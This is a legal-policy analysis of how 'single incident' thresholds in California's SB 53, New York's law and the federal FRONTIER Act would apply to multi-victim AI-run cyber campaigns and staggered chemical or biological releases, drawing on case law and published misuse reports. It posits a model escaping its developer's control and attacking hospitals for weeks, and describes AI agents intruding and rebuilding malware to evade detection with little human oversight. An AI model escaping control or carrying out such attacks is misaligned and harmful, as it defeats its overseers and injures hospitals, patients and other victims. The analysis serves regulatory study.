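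The word "single" limits the number of incidents, but how much one incident can include depends on the meaning of "incident". The July 2025 version of SB 53 referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". "Single" most naturally modifies all three nouns, and a single scheme can contain many acts.

The word "single" also appears only before "incident". In Counsel Stack's copy of the California definition, the incident must involve a frontier model "engaging in conduct" that is "a cyberattack" or one of the listed crimes. Nothing in the context prevents "a cyberattack" from including the plural, so one incident could involve many cyberattacks. This is probably the best textual argument against treating each attack as its own incident. Using hundreds of copies of the model doesn't change this, since they are all copies of one trained model.

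A developer could cite the reporting rules as some support for reading "incident" as a short event. The New York State Senate's text and California's law both require a report to give "the date" of a critical safety incident, and a 40-week campaign has no single date. In *Morgan* (2002), quoted in Proskauer's *Third Circuit Clarifies Continuing Violation Doctrine*, the Supreme Court contrasted separate acts of discrimination with a hostile work environment, which "cannot be said to occur on any particular day".

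The argument from the date has only modest force, however. The same form must also cover a loss of control, which could last for weeks too. A developer could give either the day the incident began or the day its harm passed the threshold. In the 40-week campaign, the harm would pass the threshold in week 34, when the agents hit the 334th hospital.

### Harm "arising from" one incident

"Arising from" concerns the source of the harm, so the harm need not happen during the incident. If an attack disrupts a patient's treatment and she dies three weeks later, her death could count. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, instead refers to harm "in a single incident", which sounds narrower, but a court would give more weight to the words of the bill.

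Federal judges have disagreed about a similar phrase in the Class Action Fairness Act, which lets defendants move many large lawsuits from state to federal court. A group lawsuit can stay in state court if the injuries are local and all its claims "arise from an event or occurrence" in that state, so judges have had to decide how long an event can last.

In *Abraham v. St. Croix Renaissance Group, L.L.L.P*, Smith (2013) read "an event" broadly for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. More than 400 people said that wind had blown hazardous dust from a former refinery onto their homes for years. The owner argued that "an event" had to be one distinct incident. Smith found some merit in this grammatical point but rejected the conclusion. He noted that people call the Civil War an event, though it lasted four years and had many battles. Circumstances that "share some commonality and persist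 over a period of time" could therefore be one event.

In a dispute over one oil well, the Fifth Circuit (2014) accepted that the law requires a *single* event but held that the event "need not be constrained to a discrete moment in time", according to 600 Camp's *167 plaintiffs + 1 oil well = remand to state court* (2014). Justia's *Spencer v. Specialty Foundry Products Inc* (2020) summarizes an Eleventh Circuit case in which former foundry workers sued ten companies over the products they supplied. The court also accepted that an event can continue over time, but it did not find such an event in that case.

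The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed in *Allen v. Boeing*. More than 100 residents of Washington State had sued over chemicals that spread from an aircraft factory for decades. The court ruled that this was not a single event (Wroe, Kelley and Aparicio, *Ninth Circuit Opens the Door to a Federal Forum for Environmental Mass Torts*, 2015). The majority read "event or occurrence" as "a single happening" (Willamette Law Online, *Jocelyn Allen v. The Boeing Company*, 2015).

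The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the principle that courts should read exceptions to that Act narrowly. That principle does not apply to SB 53, because the phrase is in the main definition and the legislature asked for a liberal construction. State courts also do not have to follow federal rulings when interpreting their own state's laws.

The broader rulings still give little support for treating the slow hospital campaign as one incident. Each continuing event those courts recognized had one physical source, a refinery or a well, while the hospitals share only an attacker. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Nevada v. Bank of America*, is closer to a campaign. The state accused a bank of misleading borrowers in thousands of separate dealings, and the court did not treat them as one event.

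Rawlinson's dissent in *Jocelyn Allen v. the Boeing Company* favored the broader reading, but she still thought the Nevada result made sense because each loan depended on the borrower's own circumstances. She would not necessarily have called the Civil War a single event either. She also pointed out that Nevada had never argued that its case involved one event, so the ruling has limited weight.

A lawyer who relies on the broader rulings also has to explain why "incident" should cover as much as "event", because these cases treat an incident as smaller than an event. Smith contrasted an "event" with "a specific incident" that lasts minutes, hours or days, and the Eleventh Circuit described an event as the result of "a series of connected, harm-causing incidents". The distinction is not strict, since one of the dictionaries Smith cited defines an occurrence as "an event or incident".

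"Arising from" is more useful when one early act by the model leads to all the later harm. Suppose the agents break into a company that supplies software to all 400 hospitals, then use that access to rob the hospitals over 40 weeks. The first break-in is itself a cyberattack, and every later loss arguably arises from it. Similarly, if a model escapes its developer's control in March and attacks the hospitals until December, the escape could be the single incident from which all the harm arises, because evading control is listed conduct.

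The developer would reply that each later attack is a new incident and the immediate source of the loss. The trial judge in *Abraham* had limited continuing events to those without a "superseding occurrence or significant interruption" that breaks the chain of causation. Later attacks by the same escaped model might not break the chain, because the escape made them possible and the danger never stopped.

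An operator's order to attack is a weaker starting point, because the incident must involve the model doing something on the list, and a human giving an order does not meet that requirement. A shared software flaw is also weaker, because it is a condition that existed before the attacks, not an event. Grouping attacks by flaw therefore has little support in the text, although the SEC and European regulators use versions of this rule for other purposes.

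### Purpose and drafting history

The laws' purposes favor a fairly broad reading. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that AI could "facilitate large-scale operations" and attacks on organizations and critical infrastructure. New York's legislators wrote that reports should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which would include months of attacks on hospitals.

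But these statements do not settle how much harm should trigger the laws. The same committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". A court can use the laws' purpose to choose between two plausible meanings of "incident", but it would need stronger evidence to adopt a meaning outside the word's ordinary use.

The biggest obstacle to the plan rule in California is the legislature's removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeals court treated the rejection of a specific provision as highly persuasive evidence that the final law does not include it. The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to Congress in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). A judge who held that a common plan is enough by itself would restore much of what the legislature removed.

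The deletion is much weaker evidence about the time rule. The July text listed "incident" separately from "scheme", so "incident" already had a separate meaning. If a coordinated attack in one night counted as an incident under the July text, it still counted as one in September.

New York's law defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Its drafters could have used similar language to treat coordinated events as one incident, but they did not. This counts slightly against the plan rule, though the definition probably had nothing to do with campaigns.

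The Future of Privacy Forum listed the omission of "single incident" from the June federal draft as a notable difference from the state laws, so at least one organization thought the phrase affected what the law covered.

### The case for and against the overnight campaign

The strongest case for counting 400 hospital attacks in one night as one incident starts with how people would describe them. Reporters would write about "the attack on the hospitals", just as they wrote about the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit computers in about 150 countries within days. The attacks also have the same operator, purpose and model. Kagan's reasoning and New York's definition of a single criminal incident both support grouping them.

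This reading also treats similar harm alike. If an AI agent released one self-spreading program that shut down all 400 hospitals before morning, almost everyone would call it one incident. An operator could get the same result by running 400 copies of the agent and assigning each one a hospital. It would be odd if the first attack met the threshold and the second fell $997 million short because the operator had divided the work.

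The argument against reading the campaign as one incident is that each agent studies a different hospital's network, finds a way in and makes its own demand. The 150 attacks that do not use the shared flaw could each have succeeded without the others. On this view, the campaign is more like the thousands of dealings in the Nevada case than one night of burglary in one building.

The developer could add that timing alone cannot make separate attacks one incident. If two criminals who had never met attacked different hospitals on the same night, nobody would call it one incident. On this argument, only the operator's plan could join the 400 attacks, but a plan is a scheme, and California's legislature removed the word "scheme" from the bill.

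That last argument is a good one, but it probably fails. Removing "scheme" means that a common plan is no longer sufficient by itself, but a court can still consider the plan along with the timing. Kagan weighed both, and New York's test for a single incident includes "circumstance" as well as time. The overnight campaign has both a common plan and close timing, while the two strangers share only the timing and the 40-week campaign has only the plan. A court that gave "incident" its ordinary meaning would therefore more likely than not count the overnight campaign as one incident.

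### Which campaigns are likely inside and outside

The following judgments assume that the agents work without meaningful human oversight, that the other parts of the definition apply, and that property losses exceed $1 billion only when added together.

| Campaign | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One self-spreading program hits 400 hospitals in a night | Inside | One act by the model causes all the harm |
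| One operator's agents attack 400 hospitals separately in a night | Probably inside | The attacks share a time and a plan |
| Agents attack 400 hospitals over several days without a pause | Uncertain | The plan is clear, but courts often separate acts on different days |
| Agents break into one supplier, then rob its customers for months | Uncertain | The losses may all arise from the first break-in |
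| A model escapes, then attacks 400 hospitals over 40 weeks | Uncertain | The harm may all arise from the escape |
| One operator's agents attack 400 hospitals separately over 40 weeks | Probably outside | Only the operator and plan join the attacks |
| Unrelated criminals use the same flaw against 400 hospitals | Outside | Neither a plan nor one act by the model joins the attacks |

It is uncertain whether attacks over several days would count as one incident, because a day is not a natural limit for AI agents, which can work for 72 hours without stopping. In *Wooden*, Kagan was describing how courts had treated offenses such as burglary and robbery, where a criminal usually goes home between crimes. A court could see one uninterrupted attack if the agents move from one hospital to the next without a break, but the case for one incident is much weaker if they stop for two days and return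 with a new list of targets.

The earlier example of 400 organizations robbed over six weeks probably does not count as one incident. It has one operator and one plan, but six weeks is a long time for an incident. It would be more likely to count if each break-in gave the agents passwords for the next, because the thefts would then depend on one another.

All these judgments concern past harm. A developer assessing future risk must also consider whether its model could carry out a campaign overnight, even if every real campaign so far has been slow.

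New York could settle some of the uncertain cases by regulation before a court does. The federal bill leaves less room for this. The House text would let an Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and raise the computing and spending thresholds that decide which companies are covered, but its rulemaking section does not expressly grant the power to define an incident. If the Under Secretary still adopted a rule for grouping attacks into one incident, federal judges would not have to defer to it, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

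## Have AI-run cyber campaigns come near the threshold?

No AI-run cyber campaign on the public record has a known loss near $1 billion. Investigators have published ransom demands of at most a few million dollars per victim, and many campaigns have no published figure. Some campaigns in 2026 reached hundreds or even thousands of organizations. If each organization had lost as much as an average data breach costs, the total would have been close to $1 billion or well above it. But people usually chose the targets and approved important steps, which may put these campaigns outside the state laws regardless of the losses.

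### The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

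Anthropic did not report how many victims paid. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the threshold. At that rate, the criminal would have needed almost ten years to pass $1 billion.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a handful of them. Claude agents worked on several targets at once and did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic published no estimate of the losses.

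Espionage may add little to the statutory total even when it does great harm. Data can be property, but a company still has its files after a spy copies them. A lawyer could argue that copying a secret design damages it, because the design loses value once a rival has it. The developer would answer that the company still owns everything it owned before, and that a fall in its share price does not count toward the total.

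### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical. It can also see only attacks that use its own models. Larger campaigns that used other companies' models could be missing from the public record.

The cases with the most victims involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them used AI agents for nearly all of the work. It broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. It also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.

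A break-in at a different software provider led to the theft of data from thousands of its customers. Claude seems to have had a smaller role in this attack. It helped the attacker understand the provider's systems, gain wider access and build tools for copying data in bulk.

A Russian-speaking attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same attacker later targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, using one successful method with small changes each time. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

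Anthropic linked another campaign to Russian espionage. It had more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations and had agents search for software flaws around the clock. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns.

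| Campaign | Targets | Duration | What people did | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organizations | One month | Set the goals and directed the operation | None published |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30, with a handful breached | Not published | Chose targets and approved key steps | None published |
| ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | One software provider and about 200 customers | About 34 hours for one part | Set general goals | None published |
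| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | About 30 | About four days | Set the scope for each target | None published |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 | Not published | Refined the automated workflows and directed intrusions | None published |
| Changsha group, 2026 | About 50 | Not published | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions | None published |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | At least four websites breached | About a month | Gave agents their tasks | None published |

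The missing loss figures are a serious gap. Anthropic can see what its model did, but not what victims later paid criminals or spent on repairs. A developer required to report harm above $1 billion would face the same problem, since it would need loss figures from hundreds of organizations that are not its customers.

### Did the models act without meaningful human oversight?

Under the state laws, a cyberattack is listed conduct only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Any one of these, if meaningful, excludes an attack from this part of the definition.

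The 2025 espionage campaign is the best case for examining that word, because Anthropic published examples of how people and agents divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours on an intrusion, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what the group would keep.

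A court would probably find the human oversight in this campaign meaningful, because a person who decides whether each break-in goes ahead has real control over it, however quickly they decide. The operators also had to check Claude's results, since it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. A lawyer who wanted the campaign to count could argue that a few minutes of review after hours of work is a formality, and could cite Anthropic's own description of "minimal human oversight".

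The lawyer could also argue that only oversight meant to prevent harm should count, so a spy's approval of a break-in would not. This reading fits the purpose of a safety law but not the text, which refers to "human" oversight without saying whose. The next item on the list, evading control, names the developer and the user, so the drafters could have named a particular overseer here too.

The condition applies to the model's conduct, which can vary within one campaign. The attacker who targeted the AI companies had one system in which a person directed the agents, and another in which agents tested and exploited websites "without human supervision". Only harm from the unsupervised system would clearly be eligible. A court might have to sort a campaign's losses by how closely people supervised each attack before adding any together.

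The ShinyHunters affiliate comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its agents did nearly all of the work, and Anthropic wrote that operators in such intrusions often gave the AI a general goal and let it work until the task was done. The 200 customers' losses arguably all arose from the break-in at their software provider. But a person may have checked the agents' progress, and a developer would look for evidence of that.

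The table applies both tests, on the view that an incident requires either close timing or one early act by the model that leads to the later harm.

| Campaign | Could the attacks be one incident? | Did the model act without meaningful oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Probably not, because the attacks took a month | Probably not |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | Uncertain, because many attacks ran at once but the total period is unknown | Probably not |
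| ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | Arguably yes, through the first break-in | Uncertain, but the best case |
| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | Uncertain, because four days is a borderline period | In some attacks |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Probably not, because it had many separate operations | Probably not in the intrusions |
| Changsha group, 2026 | Probably not, because it had separate projects and targets | Uncertain |
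| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Probably not, because the attacks took about a month | Uncertain |

The 2025 extortion case shows that people can still direct a highly automated campaign. Claude chose how to enter networks, which data to take and how much money to demand, but Anthropic wrote three months later that people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations".

The overnight campaign is more likely than the slow one to meet both conditions, unless the operator has a team of reviewers. If reviewing a break-in takes 2 to 10 minutes and reviewing the stolen data takes another 5 to 20, each victim needs 7 to 30 minutes of a person's time. At that rate, one person could review 20 to 85 victims in a ten-hour night. A lone operator who wanted to hit 400 organizations overnight would have to skip most reviews or make them too short to matter much.

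A different kind of test, which needs no loss figure, would have flagged the espionage campaign. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. A state-sponsored espionage attack with AI assistance triggered immediate escalation. Some of the criteria apply before anyone has confirmed harm, and another groups small incidents that share a root cause.

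### How the federal "cyber weapon" clause could change the result

Suppose the espionage group had robbed 400 companies of $3 million each in one night, with people carefully approving every break-in. A court might well treat the thefts as one incident with $1.2 billion in losses. The campaign would still fall outside the state definitions, because the model would not have acted alone or escaped anyone's control.

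The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, could cover this campaign under its clause on cyber weapons. The clause has no condition on human oversight and requires only that the model's help was "not publicly available".

Whether the clause applies would depend on the tools. The Changsha group's agents wrote working exploits for network and security equipment, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. If a gang used such an exploit to cause a billion dollars of damage, the exploit would be a strong candidate for a cyber weapon. The 2025 espionage group mostly used standard open-source security tools, so its lawyers' best argument would be that the model provided only what the public could already get.

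A developer might go further and argue that help from a model on general sale is always publicly available. A court would probably resist that reading, because the clause would then hardly ever apply to a released model. The bill's exclusion for public information supports a narrower reading. It requires the information to be in "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a model's own answers do not make something public. But the weapons clause lacks that phrase, so the developer would have an argument.

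The clause might also make the attacks easier to count as one incident. If a model helps a gang write one exploit in March, and the gang uses it on 400 companies until December, a lawyer could argue that the model's help was the incident and that all the later losses arose from it. The developer would reply that "incident" in the bill means the attack that causes the harm, and that each use of the exploit is a new attack. The lawyer's argument would be much weaker if the gang used a different exploit on each company.

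### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Government agencies reported many more AI-assisted attacks in the last months of 2026, but few of their figures measure anything close to what the laws count. In its 24 November post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that organizations in several sectors had suffered attacks from "agentic offensive frameworks", which are tools that security testers built to let AI agents probe networks and that criminals now also use.

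The NCSC did not report the number of incidents or the losses they caused. It described some downtime and some cases in which attackers gained a foothold for later activity (Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Three weeks earlier, the agency's officials had sounded less certain, saying that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The statements may not conflict, since attackers can switch to AI tools without exploiting more flaws overall.

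Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring rate. AI involvement in many of the breaches is suspected but not confirmed. The figure also counts reports rather than attackers, so it doesn't show how many campaigns there were.

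On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses a language model to automate intrusions. According to the alert, which appears in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers were using ARTEX by August. They used it to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised a supply chain that served customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data backup service, and then tried to sign in to accounts belonging to more than 2,250 organizations further down the chain.

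The FBI broadened its warning on 5 December. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

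| Figure | What it counts | Is AI involvement established? |
|---|---|---|
| "Marked rise" since September, UK | AI-assisted attacks that the agency has seen, without a number | Yes, according to the agency |
| 830 in 16 days, Japan | Reports of breaches by unauthorized access | Suspected in many |
| About 67,000, South Korea | People whose information attackers took | Yes, according to the FBI |
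| More than 2,250 | Organizations' accounts that attackers tried to enter | Yes, according to the FBI |
| "Numerous", US | Attacks to which CISA responded | Yes, according to the agency |
| 832 in a year | Claude accounts linked to malicious cyber activity | Yes |
| 8,427 from June to November | ARTEX control panels visible on the internet | Yes, but not all belong to attackers |

Anthropic reported banning the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. One attacker can hold many accounts, and an account may have caused no damage. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays the ARTEX figure, which includes copies run by researchers and security testers.

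ARTEX attacks don't together count as one incident, because the criminals and state-sponsored groups that use the tool have different purposes and no common plan. A single ARTEX campaign can try thousands of accounts, but typical campaigns are probably much smaller.

It is also unclear whether these attacks meet the condition on human oversight. ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Choosing a target is less involvement than approving each break-in. The agents arguably work without meaningful supervision if a person enters a list of companies and leaves them to run, but not if the person watches and corrects them.

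The choice of model may matter even more. The NCSC said that attackers often pair these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or buy illegally resold access to other companies' models. An open model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so damage from it would not count under any of these laws. An attack that runs on stolen access to a frontier model could count. Anthropic's cyber cases of 2026 raise the same issue because they involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not the stronger Fable or Mythos models. A lawyer would have to establish how much computing power was used to train the particular model.

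### NotPetya, MOVEit and ordinary online fraud

Cyberattacks caused more than $1 billion in damage long before AI agents could carry them out. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

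If a frontier model released a program like NotPetya without meaningful human oversight, it would be the easiest case for the single-incident requirement, because one act would cause all the damage. Part of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was lost sales, which may not count as lost property, but the total would pass the threshold even if nearly nine-tenths of it were excluded.

In late May 2023, the criminal group Clop began using a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to copy data from one organization after another. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organizations and about 95 million affected people. Clop carried out the attacks through the same flaw, starting over one holiday weekend. That makes them a better candidate for a single incident than attacks carried out over most of a year, although they did not spread by themselves.

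Estimates of the MOVEit losses vary widely. At $165 per person's record, an average that Emsisoft took from IBM, the cost comes to almost $16 billion. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, estimated that Clop would earn $75 million to $100 million. If only ransom payments count as lost property, MOVEit reached at most a tenth of the threshold. If the costs of investigating, notifying people and repairing systems also count, it far exceeded the threshold. The definition of "property" could therefore settle a case like this one without anyone having to decide what counts as an "incident".

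Online fraud shows why adding up every crime would make the threshold almost meaningless. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Reported losses therefore passed $1 billion about every 22 days. But they came from hundreds of thousands of crimes by mostly unconnected people, and three weeks of such crimes would not normally be called a single incident.

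Anterola and colleagues also cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They caution that this figure is not directly comparable to SB 53's threshold. It includes money companies spend on defense, and it covers a year of separate crimes, while the threshold applies to a single incident.

### How many attacks would it take to exceed $1 billion?

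To exceed the $1 billion threshold, a campaign would need from fewer than a hundred to more than fifty thousand victims, depending on the average loss per victim.

| Loss per victim | Where the figure comes from | Victims needed |
|---|---|---|
| About $19,300 | Average complaint to the FBI's center in 2024 | About 51,800 |
| $75,000 | Low ransom demand in the 2025 extortion campaign | 13,334 |
| $500,000 | High ransom demand in the same campaign | 2,001 |
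| $2.5 million | Most that the Russian-speaking attacker sought from one victim | 401 |
| $4.44 million | Average data breach worldwide, IBM, 2025 | 226 |
| $10.22 million | Average data breach in the US, IBM, 2025 | 98 |

The bottom two rows, from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, make the threshold look closer than it is. About $1.4 million of the worldwide average is lost business, and most of the rest is the cost of finding the breach, responding to it and notifying people. If a court accepted only a quarter of the average as property loss, a campaign would need 901 victims instead of 226 to reach the threshold. The ransom figures have a different weakness because they are demands, which many victims do not pay.

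The nearest documented case by number of victims is the break-in that led to the theft of data from thousands of a software provider's customers. If 2,000 customers were affected, an average loss of just over $500,000 each would have passed the threshold. But Claude played a smaller role in that case, so it is less likely to have acted without meaningful human oversight.

The ShinyHunters affiliate whose agents did nearly all of the work had about 200 victims, and would have needed a much larger loss from each, averaging $5 million, to reach $1 billion. If each customer had lost IBM's worldwide average, the total would have been $888 million. In both cases the real total was probably much lower than IBM's average would suggest, because the customers lost only the data that their software provider held, while the average comes from companies that were breached themselves.

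The campaign against the backup service's customers could also have reached the threshold with a fairly small loss from each victim. Across 2,250 organizations, the average loss would have needed to be about $445,000, which is within the range that the extortionist demanded in 2025. However, the FBI counted attempted sign-ins, and a failed attempt costs its target very little.

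## How would staggered chemical or biological releases be counted?

Chemical or biological releases spread over weeks would probably count as separate incidents. If each one killed or seriously injured 50 people or fewer, the attack would stay below the casualty threshold, however high its total. Releases minutes apart in one city would probably count together. But a single small release of a contagious agent can pass the threshold as the disease spreads.

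Human control matters less here than for cyberattacks, because expert-level help with a weapon is listed conduct even when people direct the attack. The result therefore depends mostly on which releases count as one incident and which victims have suffered a "serious injury".

### How contagion changes the count

Suppose a release makes 10 people seriously ill with a disease they cannot pass on. The count is 10, and it would take six such releases to pass 50. If each patient instead infects two others, who become just as ill, the first 10 cases lead to 20 more and then another 40. After two rounds of infection, one release has seriously injured 70 people.

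Even a disease that spreads too slowly to sustain itself can multiply the count. If each patient infects R others on average, and R is less than 1, the total number of cases will be about 1/(1 − R) times the initial number. At R = 0.9, 10 initial cases become about 100. Quarantine and vaccination lower R, so the same release might pass the threshold in one city and not in another. Only deaths and serious injuries count, so a mild disease could infect thousands and add almost nothing to the count.

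The words "arising from" support counting these later infections, which resemble the damage from a self-spreading program such as NotPetya. A developer could argue that a government's failure to contain the outbreak broke the chain of causation. That argument would be stronger a year into an epidemic than in its first month, but the model only has to have contributed materially to the harm.

Contagion can also make separate counting impractical. If a group releases the same agent in three cities and the outbreaks merge, investigators may be unable to tell which release infected many of the patients. A court that counted each release separately would then have to leave those patients out of every total.

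### Which illnesses are serious injuries?

California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, include none for "serious injury". They use "bodily injury" for two other reportable events, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control, so "serious injury" presumably requires more than minor physical harm.

Illness probably counts as injury, because biological weapons harm people by making them ill. If it did not count, a biological attack could reach the casualty threshold only through deaths, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended. A developer might still argue that the two are different, since California's workplace-safety law refers to "serious injury or illness" in section 6302 of the Labor Code.

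Other laws set very different standards for how bad an injury must be. The Labor Code provision covers any injury or illness that requires inpatient hospital care beyond observation or tests. For car accidents, section 5102 of New York's Insurance Law counts fractures and permanent losses as "serious injury", but a temporary impairment generally qualifies only if it prevents nearly all of a person's usual activities for at least 90 of the 180 days after the injury. New York's Penal Law defines "serious physical injury" to include any physical injury that creates a substantial risk of death. None of these definitions governs the AI laws, though a court could borrow from them.

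The choice of test makes a large difference after a chemical attack. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, describes 641 victims who came to one hospital that day. Five arrived in cardiac or respiratory arrest; two of them died and three recovered completely. The hospital admitted another 106 people with mild to moderate symptoms. A test based on hospital admission would count 111 people there, while a test based on danger to life might count only five.

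A test based on how long the harm lasts could exclude the three people who nearly died but recovered fully, and include people who seemed only slightly hurt at first. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* reports eye symptoms that persisted between 5 and 14 years after the attack. A court would probably accept either danger to life or lasting impairment as serious. It is less clear whether one precautionary night in the hospital would be enough.

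### Three attacks that involved no AI

Three historical attacks show how much the grouping rule matters. No frontier model contributed to them, so none would meet the statutory definition, and they illustrate only how releases would be counted.

| Attack | If each release counts separately | If the whole plot counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Below the threshold if only hospital patients count, above it if every illness counts | The same |
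| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Below, with at most 11 known cases from one mailing | Below, with 22 cases |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Probably below if only deaths and severe poisonings count, above if moderate poisonings count too | Above on either count |

The Tokyo attackers released sarin on five trains at almost the same moment. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) gives 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries and 980 people moderately affected. The deaths and severe injuries total 66, which passes the threshold if the five releases count as one incident. If each release counts separately, the average is about 13 per train, and one train could have passed the threshold only if it accounted for at least 51 of the 66. If moderate poisonings also count, the average is more than 200 per train, so at least one train must have passed it.

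The case for counting the five releases as one incident is stronger than it was for 400 hospitals hacked in one night. The trains were all converging on the center of one city, so the releases were fairly close in place as well as in time and purpose. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, calls them a "coordinated, simultaneous, multi-point assault". Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* refers to "the incident". The Japanese judgment on one driver's appeal, published by the Courts of Japan, describes the releases on the different trains as one crime under one conspiracy. Japanese criminal law has no authority over an American statute, but its treatment of the attack matches how most people would describe it.

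The death toll of the subway sarin attack has risen since 1995. UPI (2010) reported that court papers listed 12 deaths and that a police survey raised the number to 13. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The Subway Sarin Incident"), adds a victim who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. An attack could therefore pass the threshold years after it first seemed to fall just short.

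Aum had also released sarin in Matsumoto nine months before the Tokyo attack, killing 8 people and injuring 140, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. The cult used the same chemical in both attacks, but its immediate aims differed. It was targeting judges hearing a lawsuit against it in Matsumoto, and it wanted to stop police raids in Tokyo. A court that grouped attacks by timing would count these as separate incidents, and even one that grouped them by plan might do so.

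In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases, including 5 deaths. Investigators recovered four envelopes, two postmarked 18 September and two postmarked 9 October.

| Likely source | Cases | Deaths |
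|---|---|---|
| Letters of 18 September | 11 | 1 |
| Letters of 9 October | 8 | 2 |
| No certain link to a known letter | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 5 |

The total is less than half of what the casualty threshold requires, so the grouping rule makes no difference. But the last group of cases shows a weakness of counting each release separately. Two of the five people who died had no confirmed exposure to any known letter, although the bacteria that infected them were indistinguishable from those in the envelopes. A court could attribute their deaths to the plot with some confidence, but not to a particular mailing.

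Illness dates can also be misleading. Two people became sick in late October, during the second cluster of cases, but had handled a letter from the September mailing. A court that grouped attacks by timing would therefore need to use release dates rather than illness dates.

Medical treatment kept the total down. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics, and Jernigan and colleagues concluded that the drugs almost certainly prevented disease among Senate staff. Prevented illnesses do not count as harm that has happened, but they still matter to a developer's assessment of future risk, because the next attack might not be discovered in time for treatment.

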